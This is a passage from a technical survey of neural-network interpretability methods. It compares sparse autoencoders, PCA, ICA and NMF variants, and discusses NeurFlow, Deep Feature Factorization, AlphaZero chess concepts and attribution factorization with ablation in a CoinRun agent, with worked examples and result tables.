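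Sparse dictionary methods allow more groups than neurons from the start and restrict how many can be active at once. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the best-known example. The version in Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, takes one row of activations $a$ and computes

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(aW^\top + b), \qquad \hat a = uW$$

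Training adjusts $W$ and the constants $b$ to minimize

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \alpha \sum_g u_g$$

The second term penalizes coefficients in proportion to their size, so the description with the lowest loss uses few groups. Each row of $W$ has length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the groups longer and the coefficients smaller.

Like semi-NMF, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has non-negative coefficients and weights that can have either sign. It differs in adding a sparsity penalty and in computing the coefficients for a new input in one step, while NMF solves a small optimization problem for each input. With enough groups, an SAE could in principle separate the three features that share two neurons in the earlier superposition example.

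SAEs have their own problems. Cunningham and colleagues found that many features in MLP layers never activated on any text. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret. The reconstructions also lost information that the model needed. Replacing the activations in one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M with their reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from 25 to 40. Increasing $\alpha$ improved sparsity and reduced accuracy, with no point where the trade-off suddenly worsened. The researchers took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

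| Method | Constraint | Permitted signs | Can groups outnumber neurons? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular groups, means subtracted | Any | No | Groups readable only in combination |
| ICA | Statistically independent coefficients | Any | Not in the standard form | Mixes things whose occurrences depend on each other |
| k-means | One group per row | Coefficients 0 or 1; weights follow the data | Yes | An input with two things in it gets one label |
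| NMF | No negative entries | Non-negative throughout | Yes, but with no gain in accuracy | Merges things that always occur together |
| Semi-NMF | No negative coefficients | Activations and weights any | Yes, but only one extra group can improve accuracy | Groups cancel each other's weights |
| Convex NMF | Groups are non-negative combinations of rows | Activations and weights any; coefficients non-negative | Yes, and extra groups can improve accuracy | Higher error; groups resemble average inputs |
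| SAE | Few active coefficients | Activations and weights any; coefficients non-negative | Yes, and they usually do | Features that never activate; lost information |

### Grouping inputs or grouping neurons

K-means, as applied above, clusters the rows of $A$, so it groups inputs that produce similar activations in the layer. An analyst can also cluster the columns, which groups neurons that respond similarly across inputs. In the example, the ear column (2, 4, 0, 2) is twice the snout column (1, 2, 0, 1), and the window column is three times the wheel column. Clustering the columns by correlation therefore recovers the animal and car groups, and the fourth position is no longer a problem because it isn't assigned to a single group. However, each neuron now is, whereas factorization lets both inputs and neurons belong to several groups.

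Some methods describe only the inputs. *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) starts from a table $S$ of similarities between pairs of inputs and approximates it by $UU^\top$ with $U$ non-negative. In the paper's illustration, a lion scores highly on an "animate" dimension and a ball on both "round" and "natural". The method also works on brain recordings and human judgments, where there may be no neurons to list. But it has no $W$, so we can use it to learn how a network organizes its inputs, but not which neurons are responsible. With a suitable measure of similarity, rotating the layer's whole activation space would change what every neuron does and still give the same dimensions.

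Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) group neurons in *NeurFlow*, starting from one class of an image classifier and working backwards. For each neuron, they cut the images of that class into patches of various sizes and collect the 50 patches that activate the neuron most. They look in the previous layer for a small set of neurons, usually 16, whose removal would most change which patches are in that top 50. They can't test every set, so they estimate each neuron's influence with integrated gradients, which adds up the effect of its activation on the target neuron as that activation rises from zero to its actual value. They call the selected neurons core concept neurons.

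A neuron's 50 patches may show several different things, so the method next clusters them by the activations they produce in the layer. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars would get one cluster of cat patches and one of car patches. The method then clusters these patch clusters across neurons, and two neurons belong to the same group if they have patch clusters in the same larger cluster. Because the method clusters inputs first, a neuron with two meanings can join two groups, which the usual clustering of columns doesn't allow.

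NeurFlow also scores groups differently from a factorization. It divides each neuron's activation by its maximum and takes the geometric mean over the group. If two neurons are at 0.9 and 0.01 of their maximum, the score is 0.09, while an ordinary average would be 0.46. A group therefore counts as present only when all its neurons fire, whereas an NMF coefficient can be high when just a few heavily weighted channels are active.

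Cao and colleagues tested the method on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. For each of 50 target neurons, they compared the core neurons with 100 random sets of the same size. Removing the core neurons nearly always changed the target's preferred patches more than removing a random set did. In one late layer of GoogLeNet, switching off core neurons also reduced the classifier's accuracy almost to zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. These experiments support the choice of neurons but not their division into groups, because the results would be the same if the core neurons were shuffled between groups at random.

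A NeurFlow case study comes closer to testing the groups. ResNet50 sometimes labels pictures of flowers as "bee", and NeurFlow found groups for pink petals, green background and the bee itself. Switching off the petal or background group stopped the model from wrongly predicting "bee", while switching off random neurons changed almost nothing. The images whose "bee" score fell most also showed the feature the group was supposed to represent. A stricter test would have compared each group with other sets of core neurons, since we already know core neurons matter more than random ones.

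### What a constraint costs

When $A$ is non-negative, we can rank several of these methods by reconstruction error without running them. Every k-means solution is also a valid convex NMF solution, because each k-means group is represented by an average of rows. Every convex NMF solution is a valid NMF solution, because its components are weighted averages of non-negative rows. Semi-NMF allows every NMF solution, and the SVD allows any factors. For the same $k$, the best achievable error therefore falls or stays the same as we go from k-means to convex NMF, NMF, semi-NMF and the SVD. PCA does at least as well as the SVD because it also fits the channel means, which don't count toward $k$. In practice, the algorithms may stop at a local optimum, but the order usually holds.

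A constraint never improves the reconstruction, and analysts who add one accept a higher error in the hope of more readable groups. Fel and colleagues measured the increase in error by applying PCA, k-means and NMF to the penultimate layers of three image classifiers, using ten ImageNet classes and 16,000 images per class. The table gives their results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order.

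| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Share of coefficients that are zero (higher is better) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Change in groups between subsets of the data (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
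| Distance between real and reconstructed distributions (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
| Distance of reconstructions from real activations (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

PCA necessarily had the lowest reconstruction error on all three networks. K-means had the sparsest coefficients and the most stable groups. On the fourth measure, NMF did best on EfficientNetV2 and PCA on ResNet50, and the two tied on MobileNetV2. K-means was closest to real activations on EfficientNetV2 and tied with NMF on the other two networks.

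NMF won outright in only one of these fifteen comparisons, but Fel and colleagues recommend it as the best compromise. The table's first row best supports their choice. Forbidding negative numbers raised the error by 0.02 or 0.03 over PCA, while allowing only one group per row raised it by 0.11 or 0.12. Most of the sparsity and stability that NMF gains over PCA therefore comes with little extra error.

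PCA's poor stability is surprising because, unlike NMF, it can be solved exactly. A likely reason is that a small change in the data can rotate two directions when they capture nearly the same variance.

None of the five measures tests whether a person can understand the groups. To assess that, Fel and colleagues rely on example images and on earlier studies with human participants, including one by Zhang and colleagues that compared these three methods. More readable groups aren't always less accurate. ICA usually starts from the PCA directions and recombines them, which leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, and in the small example from Ding and colleagues, semi-NMF reconstructed the data almost as accurately as the SVD.

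### PCA and ICA as rivals to sparse autoencoders

PCA and ICA were the obvious baselines when researchers began to apply SAEs to language models. Cunningham and colleagues compared all three methods on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, the vector of 512 numbers that the model keeps for each token and that each layer adds to. They also tested single entries of that vector and random directions. GPT-4 wrote a description of each feature from a few passages on which the feature was highly active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages, and the feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Scores varied widely between features, with the first five SAE features in one layer scoring 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

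Averaged over 150 features per method, SAEs scored far higher than every alternative in the early layers. ICA, the best of the alternatives, matched the SAEs in layer 4, and in the last layer the SAEs had almost no advantage over the other methods. The comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers ran ICA, which was slow to converge, on less data (about four million activations).

One side experiment suggests that SAEs scored well because their features are sparse, not because they have more features than the layer has neurons. Dictionaries with fewer features than the layer has dimensions were about as interpretable, feature by feature, as larger ones, though the larger ones explained more of the activity. ICA's result fits this explanation, since ICA looks for components whose values don't follow a bell curve, and components that are usually near zero and occasionally large meet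 that criterion.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared SAEs with PCA by intervening on the larger Pythia-410M. The model completed sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to", where an earlier clause had named Alice and Bob. They also ran it on the same sentence with Bob's name replaced, copied features one at a time from that run into the original run, and measured how quickly the original run's predictions moved towards those of the other run. SAE features needed fewer copies than PCA directions, but a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage. The sparsest dictionaries never got as close to the target predictions, because their reconstructions were less accurate.

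A later benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), was much less favourable to SAEs. It tested whether methods could detect a named concept in text and whether adding a direction to the activations could make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B write about it. It used 500 concepts per task, sampled from published descriptions of SAE features, which should have favoured SAEs. But SAEs were not competitive on either task and did worse than difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best.

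*AxBench* includes PCA but not ICA, and we can learn little about factorization from the way it uses PCA. Wu and colleagues collected texts that all contained a concept, subtracted their average activation, and took the first principal direction of what remained. Subtracting the average removes what the texts have in common, which may well be the concept itself. This is the same problem as in the dog's head example. Difference-in-means keeps this common part.

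The two evaluations of SAEs measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. Cunningham and colleagues wrote a description for each feature and checked whether it predicted the feature's activity. *AxBench* started from a description and checked whether the feature could detect or produce that concept. If a feature's description is slightly wrong, the feature can pass the first test with a mediocre score and still fail the second.

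In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that poor labels and poor choice of features explain much of the *AxBench* result. They took posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that were active on posts with a given tag and rarely on others. Of these, they kept only the features that strongly affected the model's output, and tuned the steering strength separately for each. With these features, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, but less well than prompting.

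This result supports SAE directions more than it supports SAEs as a method. SAEs were originally appealing because they find features without labels, but Jørgensen and Hansen needed labels to find the good ones. They also kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas *AxBench* sampled its concepts without checking how well a feature matched them. They found signs that SAEs with many active features can steer a model as well as sparser ones. If so, the sparsity that made features easier to describe in 2023 may matter less for controlling a model.

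## Grouping the activations of one image or of many

Every method described so far starts from an activation matrix, and the analyst chooses whether its rows come from one photograph, a few dozen photographs of one subject, or thousands of inputs. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but when many inputs share one set of groups, each group has to fit all of them. The choice of inputs therefore affects how well the groups describe any single input and whether a group's name still applies to another.

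### Explaining one photograph

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al.) computes groups for one photograph at a time. For example, an analyst might take a photograph of a Labrador retriever and a tiger cat and choose mixed4d, a layer about two thirds of the way through GoogLeNet. For a 224 × 224 image, this layer outputs 528 channels on a 14 × 14 grid, or 103,488 activations. The analyst flattens them into a 196 × 528 matrix and runs NMF. The accompanying code uses six groups by default, so NMF produces 196 × 6 coefficients and 6 × 528 weights.

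Each group's 196 coefficients form a 14 × 14 heat map. The interface lays this map over the photograph, in a different colour for each group, to show where the group is present.

A user can learn very little from a list of 528 weights, so Olah and colleagues use feature visualization to turn them into another kind of picture. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the layer's activations, counting each channel in proportion to its weight in the group. A group of ear detectors might produce an image full of floppy ears. Showing photographs in which the group is strong can mislead. If most dogs in the collection stand on grass, a user can't tell whether the group responds to dogs or to grass.

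The last step estimates how much each group affects the score for a class, such as "Labrador retriever". The gradient of the score gives the rate at which the score would rise if a particular activation increased. The analyst multiplies the group's share of each activation by this rate and adds up over all positions $p$ and channels $j$:

$$s_g = \sum_{p,j} U_{pg} W_{gj}\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{pj}}$$

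Here $y$ is the class's score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. In the earlier four-channel example, the activations at the fourth position were the sum of an animal group (2, 1, 0, 0) and a car group (0, 0, 1, 3). Suppose the score for "dog" rises by 0.5 per unit of ear and 0.2 per unit of snout, falls by 0.1 per unit of wheel, and does not depend on windows. The animal group then contributes 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.2 at that position, and the car group contributes −0.1.

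The accompanying code gives the following estimates for the photograph of the dog and the cat. The groups are listed from left to right as they appear in the photograph.

| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador retriever | 3.75 | 3.76 | −1.20 | 0.71 | −0.53 | −2.12 |
| Tiger cat | −0.51 | −0.31 | −1.98 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.77 |

The two leftmost groups provide most of the support for "Labrador retriever" and count slightly against "tiger cat". The two rightmost groups do the reverse. Group 4 raises both scores by about 0.7, so it doesn't help explain why one class scores higher than the other.

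These estimates can be wrong. The gradient describes the effect of a small change, so it may be close to zero when any one of several detectors would be enough for a class, even though removing all of them would lower the score a lot. The sum also leaves out any part of the activations that the six groups don't reconstruct. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that many methods for making such estimates, called attribution methods, appear unreliable. They are most confident in attribution between adjacent layers, where the mapping is almost linear. In their experience, attribution from high-level features was also much more consistent than attribution from the input pixels.

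### Linking groups across layers

An explanation can also follow a classification through several layers, for example from textures to ears and snouts and then to a dog's head. Olah and colleagues draw this as a flow diagram in which attribution connects the groups of successive layers. But if NMF is applied to each layer separately, the groups in different layers may not correspond. An early layer might have one group for both dog and cat fur, while a later layer has separate groups for the dog's head and the cat's head. The diagram would then show fur contributing to both heads, without showing which fur matters for which head.

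Their remedy is to make the earlier groups "compatible" with the later ones. They start with the $N$ groups of the later layer and estimate how much each activation in the earlier layer contributes to each of them. If $r_{pjm}$ is the contribution of channel $j$ at position $p$ to later group $m$, they split each activation into $N$ parts:

$$A'_{p,(j,m)} = A_{pj}\,\frac{|r_{pjm}|}{\sum_{m'} |r_{pjm'}|}$$

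The new matrix has $N$ columns for every original channel. After NMF, summing the $N$ weights that belong to the same channel turns the result back into a factorization of $A$.

Suppose the fur channel has an activation of 4 at one position on the dog and 4 at another on the cat. In the original matrix, nothing about these equal activations would lead NMF to separate them. Suppose also that three quarters of the dog fur's attribution goes to the dog-head group, and three quarters of the cat fur's attribution goes to the cat-head group. The activations then become (3, 1) for the dog and (1, 3) for the cat. One group can no longer reproduce both rows exactly, but two groups can, so NMF may give each animal's fur its own group.

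When we add the parts back together, both groups have a weight of 4 on the fur channel. They contain the same neurons and differ only in where they occur and how they affect the later layer. An analyst therefore can't find "dog fur" in a new image from the activations alone and would have to compute the attributions for that image too.

Taking absolute values keeps the matrix non-negative, but also treats a channel that suppresses a later group the same as one that supports it. Olah and colleagues were not confident this was the best way to define compatibility and wouldn't have been surprised if later work replaced it. They illustrated it with an interface but didn't measure whether compatible groups describe the network's computation better than separate ones.

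### The cost of new groups for every image

A few groups can summarize a photograph because it contains only a few things. Groups computed for a photograph of a dog and a cat would be of little use for one of a harbour, so Olah and colleagues recompute the groups for every image.

Factoring the activations of one image may be enough to understand a single classification, but the resulting groups are hard to compare across images. At six groups per image, a hundred photographs produce 600 groups, and each needs a name. Two groups that both look like "floppy ear" may weight the channels differently, and the method provides no way to decide whether they are the same. An analyst can't count how often a group occurs or check on new images whether its name fits. Olah and colleagues suggested that directions with the same meaning across images could be especially helpful for understanding several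 examples together or for comparing models.

One image also provides little evidence about which channels belong together. It has only 196 rows, and neighbouring positions often show nearly the same thing. If the only dog in the photograph has a ball in its mouth, NMF may merge the snout and the ball into one factor.

### Stacking images into one matrix

Collins and colleagues address these problems with Deep Feature Factorization, which places the activation matrices of $n$ images on top of one another and factorizes them together:

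$$\begin{pmatrix} A_1\\ \vdots\\ A_n\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} U_1\\ \vdots\\ U_n\end{pmatrix} W$$

Each image has its own coefficients, but all images share the groups in $W$. If group 3 represents legs, the third column of each $U_i$ is a heat map of the legs in that image. The images may differ in size, because size only affects the number of rows. The order of the rows doesn't matter, so NMF doesn't use information about which positions are neighbours or which come from the same image. Any compact regions in the heat maps arise because neighbouring positions have similar activations.

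Collins and colleagues tested the method on the deepest convolutional layer of VGG-19, an image classifier with 19 layers of trained weights. They used images from iCoseg, a benchmark of 38 sets of photographs. Each set shows the same subject on a single occasion, with large differences in viewpoint, lighting and pose. In five of the sets, they outlined the subject's parts, such as a gymnast's legs and torso.

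To score a group, they turned its heat maps into masks by discarding every pixel below the 75th percentile of the group's values across the set. They then labelled the group with every part that was more than half covered by the masks. The score is the area that the masks and those parts share, divided by the area that either covers. The results for the gymnast, without further processing, were as follows.

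| Number of groups | Parts matched to each group, with overlap |
|---|---|
| 1 | Whole body 43% |
| 2 | Torso and waist 35%; arms, legs and head 20% |
| 3 | Torso and waist 38%; arms and head 22%; legs 33% |
| 4 | Torso and waist 40%; torso, arms and head 33%; legs 37%; background 14% |

The heat maps show the same progression. With one group, the map covers most of the gymnast's body. With two, her midsection is separated from her limbs. With three, her arms are separated from her legs, and a fourth group covers the beam. The groups still match her legs across very different poses.

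These overlaps are hard to interpret in absolute terms. The threshold makes each group's masks cover about a quarter of the pixels in the set, however large the part is. A part that takes up 5% of the pixels could never score above 20%, even if the masks covered all of it. But the researchers label the groups using the same outlines they score them against, which makes a good match easier to get.

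Collins and colleagues conclude that the layer's activations form a hierarchy, with parts nested inside objects. The method does not guarantee this nesting, because they computed a new factorization for each value of $k$, so the groups at $k=3$ need not subdivide those at $k=2$. The nesting is only approximate, however. For photographs of elephants, the three-group factorization has one group for the back and head and another for the torso, while the four-group factorization has a single group that covers the back, head and torso.

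A single group can also separate an object from its background. The next table gives one group's overlap with the whole object, before and after a post-processing step, and the best result among three methods designed for this task. For the pyramids and the gymnast, only one of those methods had a result.

| Set | One group | After post-processing | Best specialized method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants | 65% | 76% | 75% |
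| Taj Mahal | 41% | 51% | 91% |
| Pyramids | 57% | 70% | 57% |
| Gymnast | 43% | 52% | 94% |
| Statue of Liberty | 49% | 62% | 94% |

The post-processing uses a conditional random field, a model that encourages nearby pixels of similar colour to receive the same label. It makes the coarse heat maps follow visible edges and raises the overlap by 9 to 13 percentage points. That improvement comes from the photograph rather than from the groups, so the scores without post-processing better measure what the factorization found. Collins and colleagues describe their results as comparable to those of the specialized methods. This is fair for the elephants and pyramids, but on the other three sets their method is 32 to 42 points behind the best alternative.

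They also warn that with $k=1$ the group may represent the background instead of the object, because a single group reduces the error most by reproducing whatever accounts for the most squared activation. Suppose an object activates one channel at a strength of 5 in 4 positions, and the background activates another at a strength of 2 in 30 positions. The object's squared activation totals 4 × 25 = 100 and the background's totals 30 × 4 = 120, so the group will represent the background.

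A harder test suggests that a single group often misses the object. Collins and colleagues used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday photographs, many with several objects. They computed one group for each of its 20 classes and drew a box around the largest region in each heat map. The box matched the object in 43% of cases on average, compared with 42% for the best earlier method. The rate was 79% for cats, but only 10% for bottles and 4% for chairs. The coarse heat maps are one possible cause of these failures, and the scores don't measure how often the group covered the background instead.

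An experiment on pictures of cows and horses shows the practical benefit of shared groups most clearly. Collins and colleagues computed three groups per animal, named them after looking at the heat maps of five images out of about 140, and applied these names to the whole set. With separate groups for each image, they would have had to name about 420 groups per animal. For cows, the overlap was 41% for the head, 59% for the neck and torso, and 22% for the legs, while a model trained on labelled parts reached 42%, 61% and 31%. The result for the horse's head was worse, at 29% against the trained model's 47%.

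The method may work less well on other networks. The average overlap with parts was similar across the VGG family but clearly lower for ResNet-101, a deeper classifier with a different design.

### Ten thousand chess positions

Image classifiers are a relatively easy case because parts of animals are easy to recognize. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied NMF to AlphaZero's neural network, which learned chess without human data as AlphaZero played against itself. The network estimates who will win and suggests moves. AlphaZero combines it with a tree search, which the researchers did not study.

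The network suits the method well because a ReLU keeps its activations non-negative and their 8 × 8 grid matches the chessboard. Its main part has 20 layers, each with 256 channels. McGrath and colleagues stacked the activations for 10,000 randomly selected chess positions into a matrix of 640,000 rows and 256 columns for each layer. They computed 36 groups per layer, or 720 in all. To interpret a group, they drew its 64 coefficients over the board for each of 50 random positions.

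Some groups in the early layers correspond closely to the rules of chess. One set shows where the player's pieces can move diagonally, and another shows the same for the opponent. In the first layer, these groups include only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right of the board. Each convolution combines information from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to compute whether a bishop can cross the board. A group in layer 3 appears to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would be useful for evaluating exchanges. Another group appears to mark good moves for the current player. In one position, its coefficient is high on a square where the opponent has left a queen undefended.

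Most groups in the later layers remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of groups, or that some groups may represent something too complex to understand without relating it to earlier layers. A third possibility is that a later layer no longer keeps information about a square at the matching place on its grid. The network's design encourages this alignment but doesn't enforce it. Without it, a heat map drawn over the board would be meaningless even if the group had a clear function.

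The interpretations of the readable groups are also less certain than they look. McGrath and colleagues found that their interpretations held in most of the positions they displayed, but they consider an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. They show a few groups as illustrations and don't say how many of the 720 they could interpret.

A separate analysis in the same work also reveals little about the later layers. The researchers trained probes, simple linear models that predict a human chess concept from a layer's activations. For many concepts, accuracy rose quickly through the early layers and then levelled off, typically by layer 10. In the journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), they infer that the later layers either select moves or compute things the tested concepts don't cover. Probes can only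 find concepts that someone has defined in advance. NMF doesn't need predefined concepts, but a person still has to recognize what a group shows. If the later layers represent ideas that chess players have no name for, NMF could isolate those ideas correctly and people would still find the groups unreadable. A follow-up study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looks for chess knowledge that AlphaZero has and people lack.

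### What shared groups gain and lose

Groups found from one image alone can always describe that image at least as accurately as the same number of groups shared across many images. The shared groups are also a possible solution when we factorize the image alone, so the best solution can't be worse.

Shared groups are especially likely to leave out rare features. Suppose a faint pattern has a strength of 0.5 at 20 positions in each of 1,000 images, while a strong pattern has a strength of 5 at 20 positions in just one of them. Leaving out the faint pattern adds 5,000 to the total squared error, and leaving out the strong one adds 500. If there is room for only one more group, it will represent the faint pattern. When we factorize the unusual image by itself, leaving out the faint pattern adds only 5 to the error, while leaving out the strong one still adds 500, so the group will represent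 the strong pattern instead.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, encountered a problem of this kind in a network that plays CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They computed shared groups from a few thousand frames by factorizing attributions instead of activations. When an unusual event led to extreme outputs, the groups often missed a significant part of the attribution. They suggest this happens because every frame counts equally, so rare frames have little influence on the groups, although these are often the frames that an analyst most wants to explain. Their interface displays the missing part as a "residual", so the user can at least see that the groups don't cover everything.

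Shared groups are easier to compare across inputs, but a group with the same neuron weights can mean different things in different inputs. Hilton and colleagues also factorized the activations of one CoinRun layer, reducing its 32 channels to 16 groups. One group responds strongly to coins and also responds to a white square in the top left corner of the screen, which indicates that the player is moving right at full speed. Coins never appear in the left half of the screen, so later layers could in principle use position to tell the two apart. To reveal such cases, Hilton and colleagues chose the frame with the strongest response separately for each screen position. A user who saw only the strongest examples overall might label the group "coin" and misinterpret its response to the white square.

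This experiment also shows that stacking inputs doesn't necessarily combine many neurons. Most of the CoinRun groups had nearly all their weight on one channel, so NMF mainly selected important channels rather than combining them. The shared groups still made those channels easier to survey.

Comparability also depends on what a row represents. Saini and Papalexakis (2020), in *Analyzing Representations inside Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat each image as one unit. In the layout used here, each image is a row, and each neuron at each position has its own column. This makes it easy to see which images belong to a group, but a dog on the left of an image and a dog on the right produce activations in different columns. This can cause the same alignment problem that Hoyer encountered with photographs of faces.

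Grouping many images together can reduce detail if the images are varied, because some groups have to distinguish the subjects, which leaves fewer for the parts of each one. Collins and colleagues could separate arms from legs with three groups because every photograph in the set showed the same gymnast. On pictures of motorbikes, three groups were enough to divide the wheels into top and bottom halves, a finer distinction than in the hand-drawn parts. With four groups, one represented people, who appear in 60% of those pictures.

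But additional images can also make finer groups possible. If the first photograph shows a dog with a ball, adding one of a dog without a ball can help NMF separate the snout from the ball, provided that $k$ is large enough to give each its own group.

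## Factorizing gradients, attributions and weights

Factorizing activations by minimizing squared error favours large activations, whatever their effect on the output, and using more images does not fix this. Suppose that at one position in a photograph of a dog, a grass channel has an activation of 10 and a snout channel has an activation of 1. Leaving out the grass adds 100 to the squared error and leaving out the snout adds 1, so the grass counts 100 times as much in the factorization. Suppose also that one more unit of grass would raise the "Labrador retriever" score by 0.01, and one more unit of snout would raise it by 1. Multiplying each activation by its gradient gives a contribution of 0.1 for the grass and 1 for the snout, so by this measure the grass has a tenth of the snout's effect on the score.

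The sizes of activations are also partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, we can divide the grass channel's incoming weights and bias by 100 and multiply its outgoing weights by 100 without changing the output for any image. The channel now has an activation of 0.1 and a gradient of 1, so it would have almost no effect on an NMF of the activations. Activation times gradient is 0.1 in both versions.

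### Three targets

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues name three tables that an analyst could factorize, depending on the question. The example below adds a collar channel, which is inactive because this dog wears no collar.

| Target | Question | Grass | Snout | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | What did the network detect? | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradients | What would change the output? | 0.01 | 1 | 2 |
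| Attributions | What caused this output? | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

Gradients give the collar the most weight even though the photograph contains no collar. This helps someone who wants to know how to change the classification but confuses someone who wants to know why the network made it. Attributions give the collar no weight, but they only estimate cause and have the faults of the method used to compute them. Olah and colleagues used activations to form their own groups and note that an analyst can also balance activations, gradients and attributions. *FACE*, described earlier, does something similar by using activations and adding a penalty for changed predictions.

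Most NMF programs minimize only squared error, but an analyst can change what the error counts by altering the table first. If every channel had the same positive gradient at all positions, the attribution table would be $AD$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of those gradients. Then

$$AD \approx UW \quad\Rightarrow\quad A \approx U(WD^{-1})$$

so the attribution groups would also be activation groups, fitted with more care for the channels that matter. In a real network the gradients vary from place to place. A channel with an activation of 4 at two positions might have an attribution of 0.4 at one and 4 at the other. An attribution group then has no exact translation into activations, and the analyst needs the gradients as well as the activations to score a new image.

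### Making signed values fit

Gradients and attributions can be negative. To make them fit for NMF without losing the signs, an analyst can split the table $R$ into its positive part $R^+$ and the size of its negative part $R^-$, and stack them:

$$\begin{pmatrix} R^+\\ R^-\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} U_+\\ U_-\end{pmatrix} W, \qquad R \approx (U_+ - U_-)\,W$$

Stacking the positive and negative parts doubles the number of rows, so each group has two non-negative coefficients per position, one for raising the output and one for lowering it. An analyst can instead put the parts side by side, which doubles the number of columns. The choice matters when a channel's effect changes sign. Suppose an obstacle channel has an attribution of −0.2 in one frame of a video game and +0.1 in another. Stacking treats both values as the same channel, so one obstacle group can cover both frames. Placing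 the parts side by side creates separate columns for "obstacle lowers the score" and "obstacle raises the score". These columns are never active in the same row, so NMF may put them in different groups.

### What the CoinRun network responds to

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues stacked the positive and negative parts of attributions from their CoinRun network and factorized the result. The network takes a single 64 × 64 frame and outputs probabilities for nine actions and a value, which is roughly its estimate of the chance that the player will reach the coin. The researchers attributed this value to the activations of a hidden layer. An attribution is positive if the activation raises the value and negative if it lowers it.

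They did not simply multiply each activation by its gradient, because the gradient can change as the activation grows. If $F$ computes the value from the layer's activations $A$ for one frame, their attribution is

$$R = A \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\, d\alpha$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This is the integrated gradients method that NeurFlow also uses, and its entries add up to $F(A) - F(0)$. Suppose the value rises with an activation until the activation reaches 1 and then stays flat. At an activation of 3 the gradient is zero, so activation times gradient gives nothing. The integral gives the correct answer of 1, because the gradient was 1 for the first third of the way and 3 × 1/3 = 1. Hilton and colleagues approximate the integral with ten steps, which would give 0.9 here.

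Factorizing attributions in the third of the network's five convolutional layers into four groups gave one for buzzsaws (stationary obstacles), one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for the player or enemies moving right. The researchers contrast these with the first four of the sixteen groups they got from activations, which respond mostly to walls and the ends of platforms. That comparison slightly overstates the advantage of attributions, since the order of NMF groups is arbitrary and later activation groups include coins and buzzsaws. But none of the sixteen labels mentions enemies moving left, which can kill the player, while several describe edges of platforms and boxes. We would expect this if errors in reconstructing activations are weighted as heavily for common scenery as for rare dangers.

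The groups helped explain individual mistakes. In one frame, the value rose from 95% to 98% because the network responded to a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background as if it were a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% when the player, crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw group.

Attributions also had unexpected signs. In one frame, the buzzsaw group had a positive attribution right next to a negative one. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlated features cause this. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level, a network can raise the value by 2 percentage points by adding 1 for each, or by adding 3 for the coin and subtracting 1 for the wall, and its predictions will be nearly the same. In the second case, the wall's negative attribution would accurately describe the calculation but wouldn't reliably show whether walls are bad for the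 agent.

### Blinding the agent

To check the groups, Hilton and colleagues edited the network so that later layers could no longer receive a chosen one. If $v$ is the group's list of channel weights, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\|v\|^2}$$

which removes the part of the activations that lies along $v$. For a group with equal weights on two channels, activations of (3, 1) become (1, −1), so the next layer still receives the difference between the channels but not their sum. Because each CoinRun group was nearly a single channel, as noted earlier, the edit came close to disconnecting that channel.

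They tested each version of the network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels the player failed, broken down by what it ran into.

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw group removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy group removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
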